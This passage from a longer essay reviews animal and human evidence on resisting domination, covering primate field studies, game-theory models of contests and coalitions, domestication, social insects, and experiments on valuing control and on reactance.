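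Female gorillas are better subjects because their ranks hardly change while they live together. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* (Smit and Robbins, 2025) analysed 6,871 aggressive acts among 31 females in five wild groups. On average, 42% of the aggression targeted a higher-ranking female. Yet when one female simply moved aside for another, she was the higher-ranking of the two only 16% of the time. Pregnant females, especially those late in pregnancy, targeted more powerful rivals than females who were neither pregnant nor nursing did.

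These females often challenged their superiors without gaining rank, and they took on stronger rivals when they probably needed more food. This fits a motive based on need better than a general wish for high rank. However, some may have started the quarrel rather than resisted anyone, and 85% of the aggression towards higher-ranking females was mild, such as a grunt or a bark. Smit and Robbins also inferred the females' need for food from pregnancy and nursing rather than measuring it.

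Macaques, a group of mostly Asian monkeys, show why behaviour can be a poor guide to resentment. Primatologists describe rhesus macaques as despotic, because a subordinate under attack usually flees or submits, and Tonkean macaques as tolerant, because subordinates often protest or fight back. But attacks among tolerant macaques are also milder, which makes protest safer, and a rhesus monkey that keeps quiet may resent its treatment just as much. The greater protest where dominance is weaker is therefore not clear evidence against the side-effect view.

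### When females join forces

Female bonobos often win conflicts with males, even though males are larger. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined records from six wild communities and found that males gave way in 61% of these conflicts on average. The figure ranged from 18% in one community in 2016 to 100% in another in 1998.

Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for this variation and found support for one. Females won more conflicts with males in the communities and years where they formed more coalitions, meaning that they attacked together more often. Females in one community did this about once every 11 days of observation and in another about once every 204, and 85% of their coalitions were against males. Females did not have more power when several of them were showing signs of fertility at once, which makes it harder for one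 male to monopolise them. Nor did they have more power where males made up a larger share of the community, although researchers had found such a link in macaques and several other species.

That link was strong in one version of the statistical analysis and borderline in another. The influence could also run the other way, since females who are already powerful risk less when they attack a male. Still, female bonobos don't need close kinship to act together. Most of the females' allies were unrelated to them, because female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in.

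It is harder to say whether bonobo females are resisting domination or imposing it. At one site, most female coalitions formed after a male had attacked an adult female, and at two others they formed after males had been aggressive towards the young. In many cases observers couldn't identify a trigger. The average female also outranked about 70% of the males. They may therefore resemble the foragers in Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, who must dominate a bully to stop him.

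Coalitions matter much less when we compare species. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) draws on 253 studies of 121 primate species. Females were no more likely to dominate males in species where they form coalitions than in those where they don't. Body size was a better predictor of which sex dominated. Females typically won 84% of contests where the sexes were the same size, while males usually dominated where they were more than 50% heavier. Females also did better in species that live in trees, where they can escape males more easily.

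The two findings are compatible because Huchard and colleagues compared species by whether females form coalitions at all, whereas Surbeck and colleagues counted how often females formed them within one species. Female chimpanzees form coalitions too, but not often enough in the wild to overcome the males' advantages. Counting victories is also a poor way to measure resistance, since a female who always fights back but always loses would look completely dominated in the data.

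The comparison also makes it less certain what the common ancestor was like. Boehm thought that its top-ranking member was probably male. Huchard and colleagues think that power between the sexes in our ancestors was more likely either moderately unequal or equal. They found few switches between strict male and strict female dominance in the primate family tree, which limits how well we can reconstruct the earlier stages. Power between the sexes can also vary widely within a species. Female patas monkeys won none of their contests with males in one population and 61% in another.

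### Orangutans and elephants

LeCun and Zador argued in a Scientific American essay that intelligent animals need not seek dominance. They wrote that female orangutans don't seek it, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They acknowledged that males of both species fight over mates, and suggested that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In the Facebook debate, LeCun said that orangutans show no domination behaviour and left out the fighting between males.

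Some adult male orangutans grow large cheek pads called flanges, while others remain without them for years. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, flanged males never keep company with one another and are hostile whenever they meet. Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, notes that they sometimes injure each other severely. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* confirms that flanged males can also drive unflanged ones away from females.

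Female orangutans are a better test of resistance, because they face coercion but don't seek to rule anyone. Kralick cites a 1985 study that counted 144 forced and 7 unforced matings by smaller males, and 13 forced and 15 unforced matings by larger ones. Later studies found that how often males use force depends heavily on circumstances. Females struggle, and *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* reports that Bornean females occasionally cut a forced mating short.

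This resistance comes from animals without a drive to dominate, so it counts against the idea that only animals with such a drive resist coercion. But the females may only be trying to choose the father of their young, rather than resisting domination in general. They are less likely to resist a male who has just displaced a rival, according to *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*. They also give birth only once every six to nine years, according to *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans*, so conceiving with the wrong male could use up a large part of a female's reproductive life.

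Solitary animals may seem peaceful partly because they seldom meet. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* describes a captive group in which open conflict was rare but became more common when the animals had less space. The study covered only one group, but it suggests that we should count resistance per attempt at coercion rather than per year, and by that measure female orangutans resist a great deal.

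Female elephants may lack a clear hierarchy for a similar reason. The females of a clan split into smaller parties, and *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* notes that these parties can change members within hours. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* reports that this constant splitting and rejoining makes dominance hierarchies harder to enforce. A female who is pushed around can leave with someone else, much as a Hadza forager can move to another camp. We can therefore infer little from the weak hierarchy about how she would respond to a bully she couldn't escape.

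Male Asian elephants fit LeCun and Zador's remark about testosterone fairly well. They go through periods of musth, when they signal that they are ready to mate. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* explains that musth begins with a surge of androgens, the hormones that include testosterone. But *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found that although males were more aggressive on average, the two sexes varied over the same range, so sex is only a rough guide to an elephant's temperament.

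LeCun and Zador's examples therefore don't show that an intelligent animal with no wish to dominate would accept being dominated, and female orangutans are evidence that it might not.

### How far back the trait goes

Individual resistance to coercion is probably older than the common ancestor of humans and the African apes, because orangutans resist too, and their line branched off before the gorillas' did. The ability to unite against a dominant animal is harder to date. Boehm thought it was stronger in the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees, about five million years ago, than in the earlier one they also share with gorillas. His view is plausible, but it relies on a handful of episodes and on his assumption that chimpanzees have changed less than bonobos since then.

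Similar behaviour in several apes is weak evidence that unrelated agents would develop it too, because the apes may have inherited it from a common ancestor. If they did, resistance evolved only once, and the species count as one case rather than several.

Our more distant relatives provide better evidence of a general tendency. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* reports that female feral chickens struggle against males who try to force them to mate, and that unrelated lionesses join forces to protect their cubs from males. According to work cited by Smit and Robbins, hunger can make low-ranking noble crayfish more aggressive towards those above them, and low-ranking female paper wasps may escalate fights with high-ranking females that keep them from breeding.

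Crayfish and wasps are so distantly related to apes that they probably didn't inherit this behaviour from a common ancestor. Their fights suggest that even animals with very simple brains will challenge a superior that stands between them and food or offspring. This is some evidence for convergence, though a hungry crayfish attacking a stronger rival is very different from a camp of foragers uniting against a bully. Natural selection also shaped all these animals, so studying them can't show whether an agent that never evolved would do the same.

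## When does natural selection favour resisting, and when submitting?

A crayfish that challenges a stronger rival may win a meal or get badly hurt. The habit of challenging can spread only if animals that have it leave more offspring, on average, than animals that give way. Biologists work out when this happens using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Their models include the gains and losses but not the kind of animal fighting, so they can help show which parts of resistance depend on a primate's history.

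### The price of losing

Suppose a dominant animal tries to take food from a subordinate. If the subordinate yields, it gets 0. If it resists, it wins with probability p and gains V, or loses and suffers harm C, such as an injury. Resisting is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, so it beats yielding only if p is greater than C/(V + C).

Suppose an animal gains 4 if it wins the food and loses 10 if it is injured. On average, it gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 10/14, or about 0.71. A weak animal that would win one fight in five can expect 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.2, so it should yield however hungry it looks. Even an animal with an equal chance of winning should yield to an opponent that is sure to fight, because it can expect to lose 3.

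This simplifies a model that Maynard Smith and Parker published in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can beat once everyone has adopted them. When injury is serious and both animals can see which is bigger, it is usually stable for the bigger one to stand its ground and the smaller one to retreat. Serious fights should happen mainly when the animals are unsure who would win.

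They also worked through a case in which the animals find out which is stronger by fighting, like two rams butting heads. Winning was worth 10, and the penalty for losing a round rose from 1 in the first to 16 in the fifth. If the stronger ram was certain to win every round, the loser of the first round gave up at once. If the stronger ram won only 70% of rounds, the stable strategy was to quit after losing the third. Between equals, 28% of animals quit after one loss and the other 72% went on to the fourth round.

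Real animals often behave roughly like this. *Male Pagurus minutus hermit crabs use multiple types of information* describes an experiment in which male hermit crabs faced a larger rival guarding a female. Smaller males gave up without fighting more often, and so did males that had recently lost a fight.

The model's predictions change a great deal when yielding is itself disastrous. Grafen (1987) pointed out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that the harm of losing a fight is how much worse off the loser is than if it had given way. Imagine a species in which only territory owners breed, territories last for years and empty ones are rare. An animal that leaves owners alone will probably die without offspring, so dying in a fight leaves it barely worse off. If C falls from 10 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.11, and the weak animal with one chance in five of winning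 should now attack.

Grafen used the term "desperado effect" for animals fighting because they have little to lose. The effect depends on whether losers will keep losing. A young animal that gives way to its elders can expect its own turn later, but the smallest adult in a species where size decides contests cannot. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* proposes that low-ranking animals should avoid contests when they can still raise some young without fighting. A dominant animal is therefore safer if it leaves its subordinates some chance to breed.

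### Four against one

Now suppose the weak animal has three allies, and the four of them together win with probability 0.9. If they share gains and losses equally, each gains 1 when they win and loses 2.5 when they don't. Each animal's expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.65, so resisting now benefits all four, even though none of them has become braver or more resentful.

But each would do better to let the others take the risk. Suppose one stays out of the fight and the remaining three still win with probability 0.8. If their victory frees everybody, she can expect to gain 0.8 without risking injury, compared with 0.65 if she fights. If a second animal reasons the same way and the last two have only a 0.6 chance of winning, each of those two can expect to lose 1.4, and the revolt collapses. In Buchanan's account, moral outrage helps keep people from reasoning this way.

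Weapons change both the chance of winning and the harm from losing. If a spear and an ambush raise a lone man's chance against a bully from 0.2 to 0.8, attacking is worth 1.2 to him and he needs no allies. But if the bully also has a spear, and this doubles the harm from losing to 20, the man needs a chance above 0.83 and should hold back. Weapons help the weak most when they make it easy to surprise an opponent who then can't easily retaliate.

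Being able to leave makes open fights rarer. If walking away is worth 1 to each of the four allies, they should leave, because each expects only 0.65 from fighting. They are still resisting control, because leaving puts them out of the bully's reach. A bully who knows they can leave also has a reason to demand less. An observer might then see neither fights nor departures and wrongly conclude that the allies didn't mind being controlled.

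### When coalitions pay

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, modelled when males competing for fertile females form levelling coalitions, whose members all rank below their target. In the model, the total number of offspring is fixed, the coalition doesn't change anyone's rank, and each male gets a fixed proportion, b, less than the male above him. The value of b measures how despotic the group is. A coalition can form only if its members' combined payoffs exceed the top male's and all of them would gain.

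In a group of 11 males with b at 0.2, if the top male's payoff is 100, the next gets 80, the next 64, and so on down. The males ranked fifth to eighth get about 41, 33, 26 and 21, which add up to 121, so together they can outmatch him. If b is 0.5, the males below him get 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which never add up to 100 however many males there are. Levelling coalitions therefore occur in the model only when b is below 0.5. Their members come mostly from the middle and lower ranks, since males near the top have little to gain from equality.

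Baboons fit this fairly well. Males form such coalitions in all the East African populations that Pandit and van Schaik considered, but not in southern Africa, where top males tend to monopolise fatherhood. The model is less accurate about coalition size, predicting about six members in a group of 11, while real coalitions average between two and three. Human foragers form larger coalitions, as the model predicts, and Pandit and van Schaik concluded that weapons, political intelligence or shared morality may not be needed to explain them. That conclusion is too quick, because the version of the model that fits humans ignores the cost of organising a coalition, and they suggest that language may keep this cost low.

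The model also leaves out the most common alternative to rebellion, siding with the strong. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, collected records of coalitions among male primates. In the largest set, from bonnet macaques, 594 of 1,188 coalitions were higher-ranking males attacking a lower-ranking one, and only 159 were subordinates attacking a superior.

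Ihara modelled three animals of unequal strength, where two are in conflict and the third chooses whom to help, if anyone. When allies split the prize equally, or each gets the full benefit, the third should never help a weaker animal against a stronger one. The two weakest unite only if stronger partners take a larger share and the pair is stronger than the sum of its members' separate strengths. If their strengths merely add together, the third animal does better to join the stronger one or stay out. The strength the pair needs depends on the harm from losing. If that harm is a fifth of the benefit from winning, the pair must be more than 1.4 times as strong as its members' strengths added together. With the earlier values of 4 for the benefit and 10 for the harm, and each loser suffering the full harm, the threshold is six times.

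It is also puzzling why a bystander would defend another animal's food. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, modelled groups in which one animal finds food, a second tries to take it, and a third watches and may help the finder. The helper gets none of the food and may get hurt, so it never gains directly.

An animal can gain by stopping a rival from becoming too strong, even if the rival takes nothing from it. Gavrilets assumed that animals in a group compete for shares of its reproduction, and that having more food brings a more than proportional advantage. For example, if each animal's share is proportional to the square of its food, three animals that each have 5 units will each get a third of the offspring. If one then takes 3 units from another, they have 8, 2 and 5. The squares are 64, 4 and 25, so the bystander's share falls to 25/93, or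 about 27%, although it still has 5 units. Gavrilets called the incentive to prevent this an egalitarian drive.

He then simulated 200 groups of ten to see whether this incentive could outweigh the risk of helping. It did when two equal partners fought about eight times as well as one alone, which is a demanding condition. Helping also evolved more readily in small groups and when animals could judge one another's strength accurately. Bullying fell sharply but didn't disappear. The result doesn't depend on kinship, returned favours or concern for reputation. However, each conflict in the model has only one witness, so the temptation to wait for another bystander to step in, which broke up the four allies, hardly arises.

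The models differ on whether inequality encourages revolt. In Pandit and van Schaik's model, a steep hierarchy makes levelling impossible. In Gavrilets's, it makes helping victims more worthwhile, and in Grafen's, desperadoes fight because they have been left with nothing. Much of the difference comes from how Pandit and van Schaik measure a coalition's strength. They add up what its males already get, assuming that motivation matters more than muscle, so males with almost nothing add almost no strength, although a starving animal might well fight harder than that.

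Small changes can also have large effects. In *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (2008), an earlier model by Gavrilets and colleagues, a group-wide alliance of equals becomes unavoidable past a certain threshold. Better memory, or more skill at attracting allies, could have pushed our ancestors across it. On this account, the first civilisations moved back across the threshold and became hierarchical again as differences in fighting power grew and numbers mattered less. People could then have gone from ranked apes to equal foragers to subjects of kings without much change in how they felt about being ruled.

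### Foxes bred to be tame

Some organisms pursue goals energetically and still tolerate control. A sheepdog wants food, company and something to chase, but it will lie down mid-chase when a shepherd whistles.

The best-known attempt to produce this kind of tolerance began in Russia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for friendliness towards people. He and his successors tested hundreds of animals and bred from the least fearful and aggressive. *Being a Dog*, a review of domestication, reports that the selected foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected ones. They also developed physical traits of what biologists call the domestication syndrome, a set of traits common in domesticated animals that includes floppy ears, patchy coats and shorter faces.

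Critics object that Belyaev started with foxes from a Canadian farmed population that breeders had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared the skulls of wild foxes, ordinary farmed foxes and the tame line. The wild skulls differed more from both farmed groups than the farmed groups did from each other, so much of the change probably came before Belyaev's experiment began in 1959, although the samples were small. *The taming of the neural crest* adds that most domesticated mammals have only some of the traits in the domestication syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects tameness as the cause.

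These criticisms concern whether tameness brings floppy ears and short faces with it. They cast much less doubt on the finding that breeding for friendliness produces friendlier foxes. In the terms of the contest model, the breeders changed the consequences of resistance, because a fox that bit the hand in its cage might win the encounter but left no descendants. Such selection can weaken resistance without removing an animal's other goals, since a tame fox still eats, mates and plays.

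Tameness is narrower than obedience, however. The breeders selected for calm behaviour around people, so the foxes may only have stopped seeing people as a threat. A fox that enjoys being handled has nothing to resist until someone stops it from doing what it wants. And because the founders were already fairly docile, we can't infer from the experiment how long it would take to tame a wild population.

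### Workers without offspring

In many species of ants and bees, workers accept a life of raising the queen's young and having none of their own. The usual explanation, set out in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, is kin selection. A gene that makes workers help their siblings can spread if enough of the extra siblings raised with that help carry copies of it.

In these insects, a male hatches from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so he passes all his genes to every daughter. Sisters with the same father therefore share three quarters of their genes on average, more than the half that a mother shares with her daughter. A worker spreads her own genes by raising the queen's daughters, and she would gain little by rebelling.

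Workers and queens have different interests over who produces the colony's males. Workers in most species can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, and a worker shares half her genes with a son but only a quarter with a brother. She should therefore prefer sons, and some workers do try to have them. Other workers then eat the eggs or attack the worker that laid them. Biologists call this policing, and it is a form of control exercised by other workers as well as by the queen. Kinship is only part of the reason for it. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), workers also police one another because a colony runs better when they don't all stop to lay eggs. Cooperation in an ant nest therefore comes partly from shared interests and partly from force where interests differ.

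The Mediterranean ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* is a starker case. When a colony loses its queen, workers rear a few replacements, all full sisters. The first to emerge usually inherits the colony. The later ones give way without a fight, and workers kill them. These later queens have no other way to breed, so by Grafen's argument they should fight to the death.

Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, explain why sister queens might not fight. If the younger queen yields, her sister inherits a colony worth V, which is worth 0.75V to her because they share three quarters of their genes. If she fights an equally strong sister, half the time she wins V and half the time her sister does, for an average of 0.875V. But there is a chance, d, that both die and leave the colony without an heir, so fighting is worth 0.875V × (1 − d). This is less than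 0.75V when d is greater than one in seven. For unrelated queens, yielding is worth nothing, so fighting is better at any risk short of certain death for both. Unrelated queens that found a nest together do fight in several ant species.

Relatedness alone doesn't make queens submit, because honeybee queens fight even though they are sisters. It's also uncertain whether the younger ant queens yield for their own benefit, because the workers control how much a queen eats as a larva and could be holding some of them back. But the model shows that even an agent with no future of its own may do best to accept death, if someone else will continue most of what it was working for and a fight might destroy that.

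### Did killing bullies make humans docile?

Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, thinks that humans went through something like domestication without a breeder. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a quick and often angry response to a threat, from proactive aggression, which people plan. He argues that from about 300,000 years ago, weaker men used language to plot together and kill men who dominated others by force. Over many generations, this would have removed hot-tempered bullies from the population but left the capacity for planned violence intact.

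His evidence is partly anatomical. The earliest known *Homo sapiens*, who lived in Morocco about 315,000 years ago, had shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brows than their ancestors, much as dogs differ from wolves. He also reports that people fight within their own groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do.

Wrangham considered eight other explanations, including that women chose gentler mates and people chose gentler hunting partners. He thinks most of them don't explain what stopped a violent man from taking what he wanted. For example, a man whom nobody would hunt with could still steal the meat. Weapons would have stopped him, but people had throwing spears at least 400,000 years ago, and so did other human species that show no sign of domestication. Language made killing safe for the attackers, because they could agree on a plan and strike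 when the victim couldn't fight back. In the contest model, this pushes p towards 1 and leaves little danger for each attacker.

The main objection is that nobody knows how often such killings happened. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham admitting that past rates of execution are impossible to measure. Ethnographic evidence is only suggestive. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* discusses 22 killings among the !Kung, four of which researchers interpreted as the community's action against a violent person. That figure doesn't show whether the victims left fewer children than other men, as the hypothesis requires, because a bully killed at 45 might already have a large family.

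The anatomical evidence is also weaker than it looked when Wrangham wrote. He treats the domestication syndrome as a sign of selection against reactive aggression, and the fox experiment was the main support for that link. If tameness doesn't cause the syndrome, smaller teeth and flatter brows are poor evidence about temper and may have other causes, such as changes in diet. His account of how a group could control a violent man is more convincing than his account of when such control began or how far it changed human nature.

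If he is right, however, resisting domination affected human temperament in two opposite ways. It favoured people who could keep calm, sound out their neighbours and act together, and it selected against anyone who lashed out when crossed, including at being told what to do. Humans would then have become harder for one man to rule but easier for a group to govern. This fits the !Kung hunter, who takes orders from nobody but lets the whole camp insult his meat.

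### Interests, chances and costs

Whether natural selection favours resistance depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict, how likely resistance is to succeed and what happens if it fails. The late-born queen shares most of her sister's interests. The lone subordinate would gain a great deal by resisting but has no realistic chance of success. The fox might win many fights with its keeper and still leave fewer descendants because of them. A follower may even gain from being led. Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) describe models in which people prefer a hierarchy because it settles disputes, coordinates work and stops some members from living off the rest.

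None of this depends on being a primate, which is a point in favour of the convergent account. But it supports only a tendency to resist when resistance is worthwhile, and to submit when it isn't. An agent with this tendency would resist a weak controller and submit to a strong one.

Evolved animals don't follow this reasoning closely, because natural selection works over many generations and each animal inherits only a rough rule. Cronin and Monnin report an experiment in which the first-born ant queen had lost one of her two mandibles and could barely bite. Their model suggests that a younger sister should fight such a weak opponent, since there is little danger of both dying. The younger queens still gave way, and most of them died, whereas an agent that worked out its interests afresh each time would have taken the injury into account.

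## Do people object to control itself or to what it costs them?

The younger ant queens submitted even when fighting would have served them better. People, by contrast, may resist control even when it leaves them no worse off. The convergent account doesn't predict this, so any objection to control itself needs a further explanation.

We can rarely tell from everyday life whether people object to control itself or to its results, because people who decide for themselves usually get more of what they want. An employee who hates having her manager choose her holiday dates may only dislike going away in February. Economists therefore distinguish the instrumental value of making a decision, which comes from better results, from its intrinsic value, which is what people would give up to decide for themselves even if the results were the same.

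### Paying to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value control for its own sake, using a game in which a principal can keep the right to choose a project or hand it to an agent. Whoever holds the right also decides how much effort to pay for, and more effort makes success more likely. Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which he would delegate. At that level, keeping control and delegating should have seemed equally good to him. The experimenters later showed the principals the same two prospects as plain gambles, with no agent involved. On average, the principals valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more than the gamble from keeping control, so they had been accepting a worse gamble to keep the decision. This premium was larger when the two players' interests were more closely aligned, which is hard to explain by a fear of being exploited.

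Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a simpler test with 1,422 people recruited online. Each person made ten choices between two lotteries. One stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of paying 600 points and a 75% chance of paying 1,600. The other had equal chances of paying 600 points or a larger prize, and a program adjusted the larger prize after each answer to find the amount at which the person liked both lotteries equally. Participants then learned that either they or a stranger would choose between these two lotteries. The stranger earned the same fee whatever happened. Ten more questions measured how much each participant would pay to choose, or to have the stranger choose.

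Someone who cared only about the money should have paid nothing either way, but 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 27.1% were willing to pay to avoid choosing, and 19.1% would do neither. On average, people valued making the choice at 5% of the lottery's expected payout. The figure was 5.6% among those who had answered the first ten questions very consistently, whose tastes the experimenters could be surest about, so the result probably doesn't come from mistakes about which lottery people preferred. However, the sums were tiny. The first lottery paid an average of 1,350 points, worth less than £1.35, and 5% of that is under seven pence.

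When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average payment fell by half. People seem to have paid partly to make the choice themselves and partly to stop someone else from making it. Freundt and colleagues can't rule out that some people just disliked leaving the choice to chance.

### Freedom, power and interference

People may want to keep a decision because they enjoy choosing, enjoy having power over others, or dislike others meddling in their affairs. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, separated these motives with a card game for 244 students in Cologne, half of whom could bid for the right to pick a card. A bidder who won could take the card that paid him more. If he lost, the other player picked a card to suit himself, which gave the bidder an even chance of the high or the low payoff. In a round with payoffs of 75 and 25, winning was worth 75 and losing was worth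 50 on average, so a risk-neutral bidder should have offered 25. After Neri and Rommeswinkel adjusted for each person's attitude to risk, which they measured separately, bids were still too high by about 20% of the gap between the two payoffs, or about 10 points in this round.

In half the rounds of the main game, the other player earned the same whichever card the winning bidder took, so winning gave the bidder no power over the other player. Bids in these rounds did not differ significantly from bids in the rest. In another version, the winner's box held only one card, which always paid the winner the high amount. Winning left nothing to choose and only kept the other player out, but people overbid by about as much as before. Depending on the version and statistical model, a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of bidders, though the estimates for the one-card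 version come from only 22 bidders.

Other experiments suggest that people value control because they want to bring about results themselves. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) found that people in both France and Japan valued control for its own sake, and that self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) reports that 20% of subjects turned down help they didn't need, which suggests a similar motive. The results conflict on whether people mainly want to act for themselves or to keep others out, but neither of the two experiments that tested for a love of power found much of it.

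Research on ambition supports this. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, Lammers and colleagues (2016) compared influence over others with freedom from others' influence as reasons for wanting a powerful position. People who associated power with autonomy wanted it more, while associating it with influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for more power, but gaining influence did not. *Power and Choice* proposes that people who lack power want more choice, and vice versa, because either gives them a sense of control over their lives.

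Boehm conceded that a chimpanzee's resentment of its superiors might be a side effect of its ambition. Many people, by contrast, seem to seek high rank partly so that nobody can order them about. If so, removing their wish to rule would leave much of their resistance in place. But wanting power for the sake of independence sounds better than wanting to push people around, so some participants may have described their motives too favorably.

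### Rules that cost nothing to follow

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested how people respond to a small restriction. An agent received 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who got two points for each one given. The principal could require a gift of at least 10 points or leave the agent free. Agents gave an average of about 23 points when left free and about 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. The minimum took nothing from agents who had meant to give 20, yet many of them gave less once the principal imposed it.

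The agents may have been reacting to an insult rather than to control, since setting a minimum implies that the principal doesn't trust them. The effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the experiment three times with 364 people in all, and their results largely conflicted with the original. Imposing a minimum mostly did little harm. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did no harm when both players had agreed to it, and in a later experiment the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. People seem to mind a rule less when they have a say in it or when it also binds the person who made it.

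In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when it is threatened. He called this motive psychological reactance. They may do the forbidden thing, get angry with whoever forbade it, or find the lost option more attractive. In one experiment by Brehm and colleagues, students rated some records and expected to choose one to keep. When they learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable, they tended to rate it more highly than before. Students who had never expected a choice did not.

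The wording of a rule matters too. Pennebaker and Sanders (1976) put up signs forbidding graffiti in university toilets, some worded as a polite request and others as a stern order from a security chief. The stern signs attracted more graffiti, although both kinds forbade the same thing and few people can have had an important goal that depended on writing on the wall. A purely convergent account has difficulty explaining this, because it predicts the same response to two restrictions that interfere equally with people's goals. Visitors to a public toilet have little reason to plan far ahead, which weakens the reply that they resisted the stern order because it signalled more orders to come.

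Even reactance, an apparently emotional response, depends partly on whether resistance could work, which fits the contest models. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told people that their government would lower speed limits. People tended to come round to the change when it was certain, but when there was still some chance that it wouldn't happen, they objected more and attached more importance to the freedom to drive fast.

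### Is autonomy a universal need?

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed self-determination theory, hold that all humans need autonomy, along with competence and close relationships. They define autonomy as acting in a way one endorses, which is different from independence. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions because she agrees with them is acting autonomously, while a teenager who breaks a rule only because his friends expect it is not. On this theory, people can accept a lot of direction without harm if they identify with its purpose.

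Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) found that in each of four countries (South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States), students who followed their culture's practices because they agreed with them reported greater well-being than those who followed them under pressure. This is a correlation, so happier students may have found it easier to agree with the practices. The study also measured well-being, not whether students resisted the pressure, so it doesn't directly test reactance.

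Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave anagrams to White and Asian American children aged seven to nine. White children did best, and kept playing longest, when they chose the type of puzzle themselves. Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen for them. Both groups did worse when an unfamiliar experimenter chose. The Asian American children may have felt that their mothers' wishes were partly their own, which would fit Deci and Ryan's theory. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people everywhere want to make every choice alone.

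Larger surveys have since found that people in many countries value choice for its own sake. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) measured what people in nine countries would pay for a choice with no practical benefit. The preference was widespread, but its strength differed starkly between countries. The differences appeared to go with power distance, a measure of how far a society accepts unequal power, and not with individualism, though a sample of nine countries makes this only suggestive. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority treated freedom as valuable in itself, with little difference between countries. The observers gave up nothing by valuing other people's freedom, so their answers are weaker evidence of a motive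 than a payment would be.

### Pigeons, mice and dogs

Some animals also prefer having a choice when it brings them no extra food. Catania and Sagvolden (1980) let pigeons choose between earning grain by pecking any of several lit keys and earning the same grain by pecking a single lit key. The birds tended to prefer having several keys. Voss and Homzie (1970) found that rats preferred a route with a choice of paths to one without, though both led to the same food.

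A bird that prefers having more than one key isn't resisting anyone's control. Kavanau (1967) came closer to observing resistance in captive white-footed mice, which could operate the lights and a motorised running wheel in their cages. The mice often switched on the wheel and ran in it, so they can't have disliked running itself, but when the experimenter switched it on, they promptly turned it off. They also tended to reverse his changes to the lighting. They may have been avoiding an unexpected disturbance rather than another creature's control, and a mouse may be unable to tell the two apart.

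Early research on learned helplessness seemed to suggest that animals resist until experience teaches them to give up. In experiments that Steven Maier and Martin Seligman helped run in the 1960s, some dogs could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. Most of the second group later failed to escape from a box where escape was easy, and the researchers concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions were useless.

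In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory that animals learn to be helpless, and concluded that animals instead learn that they can have an effect. Later work, mostly on rats, had indicated that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that brainstem activity produces it. When an animal can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the passive response. A rat that has once had control also stays more active during later shocks that it cannot stop.

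This finding makes it less likely that mammals have a fixed urge to resist whatever is done to them. As far as the animals could tell, nobody was using the shocks to control them, so the experiments are better evidence about how animals cope with harm than about how they respond to control by someone else. But the finding resembles Brehm's, since reactance also depends on a person believing that she had some freedom to lose. A peasant whose family has obeyed lords for generations may lack that belief.

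### People who obey and people who delegate

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that people submit to control. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. In the study Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest level, marked 450 volts, though many sweated, trembled and argued.

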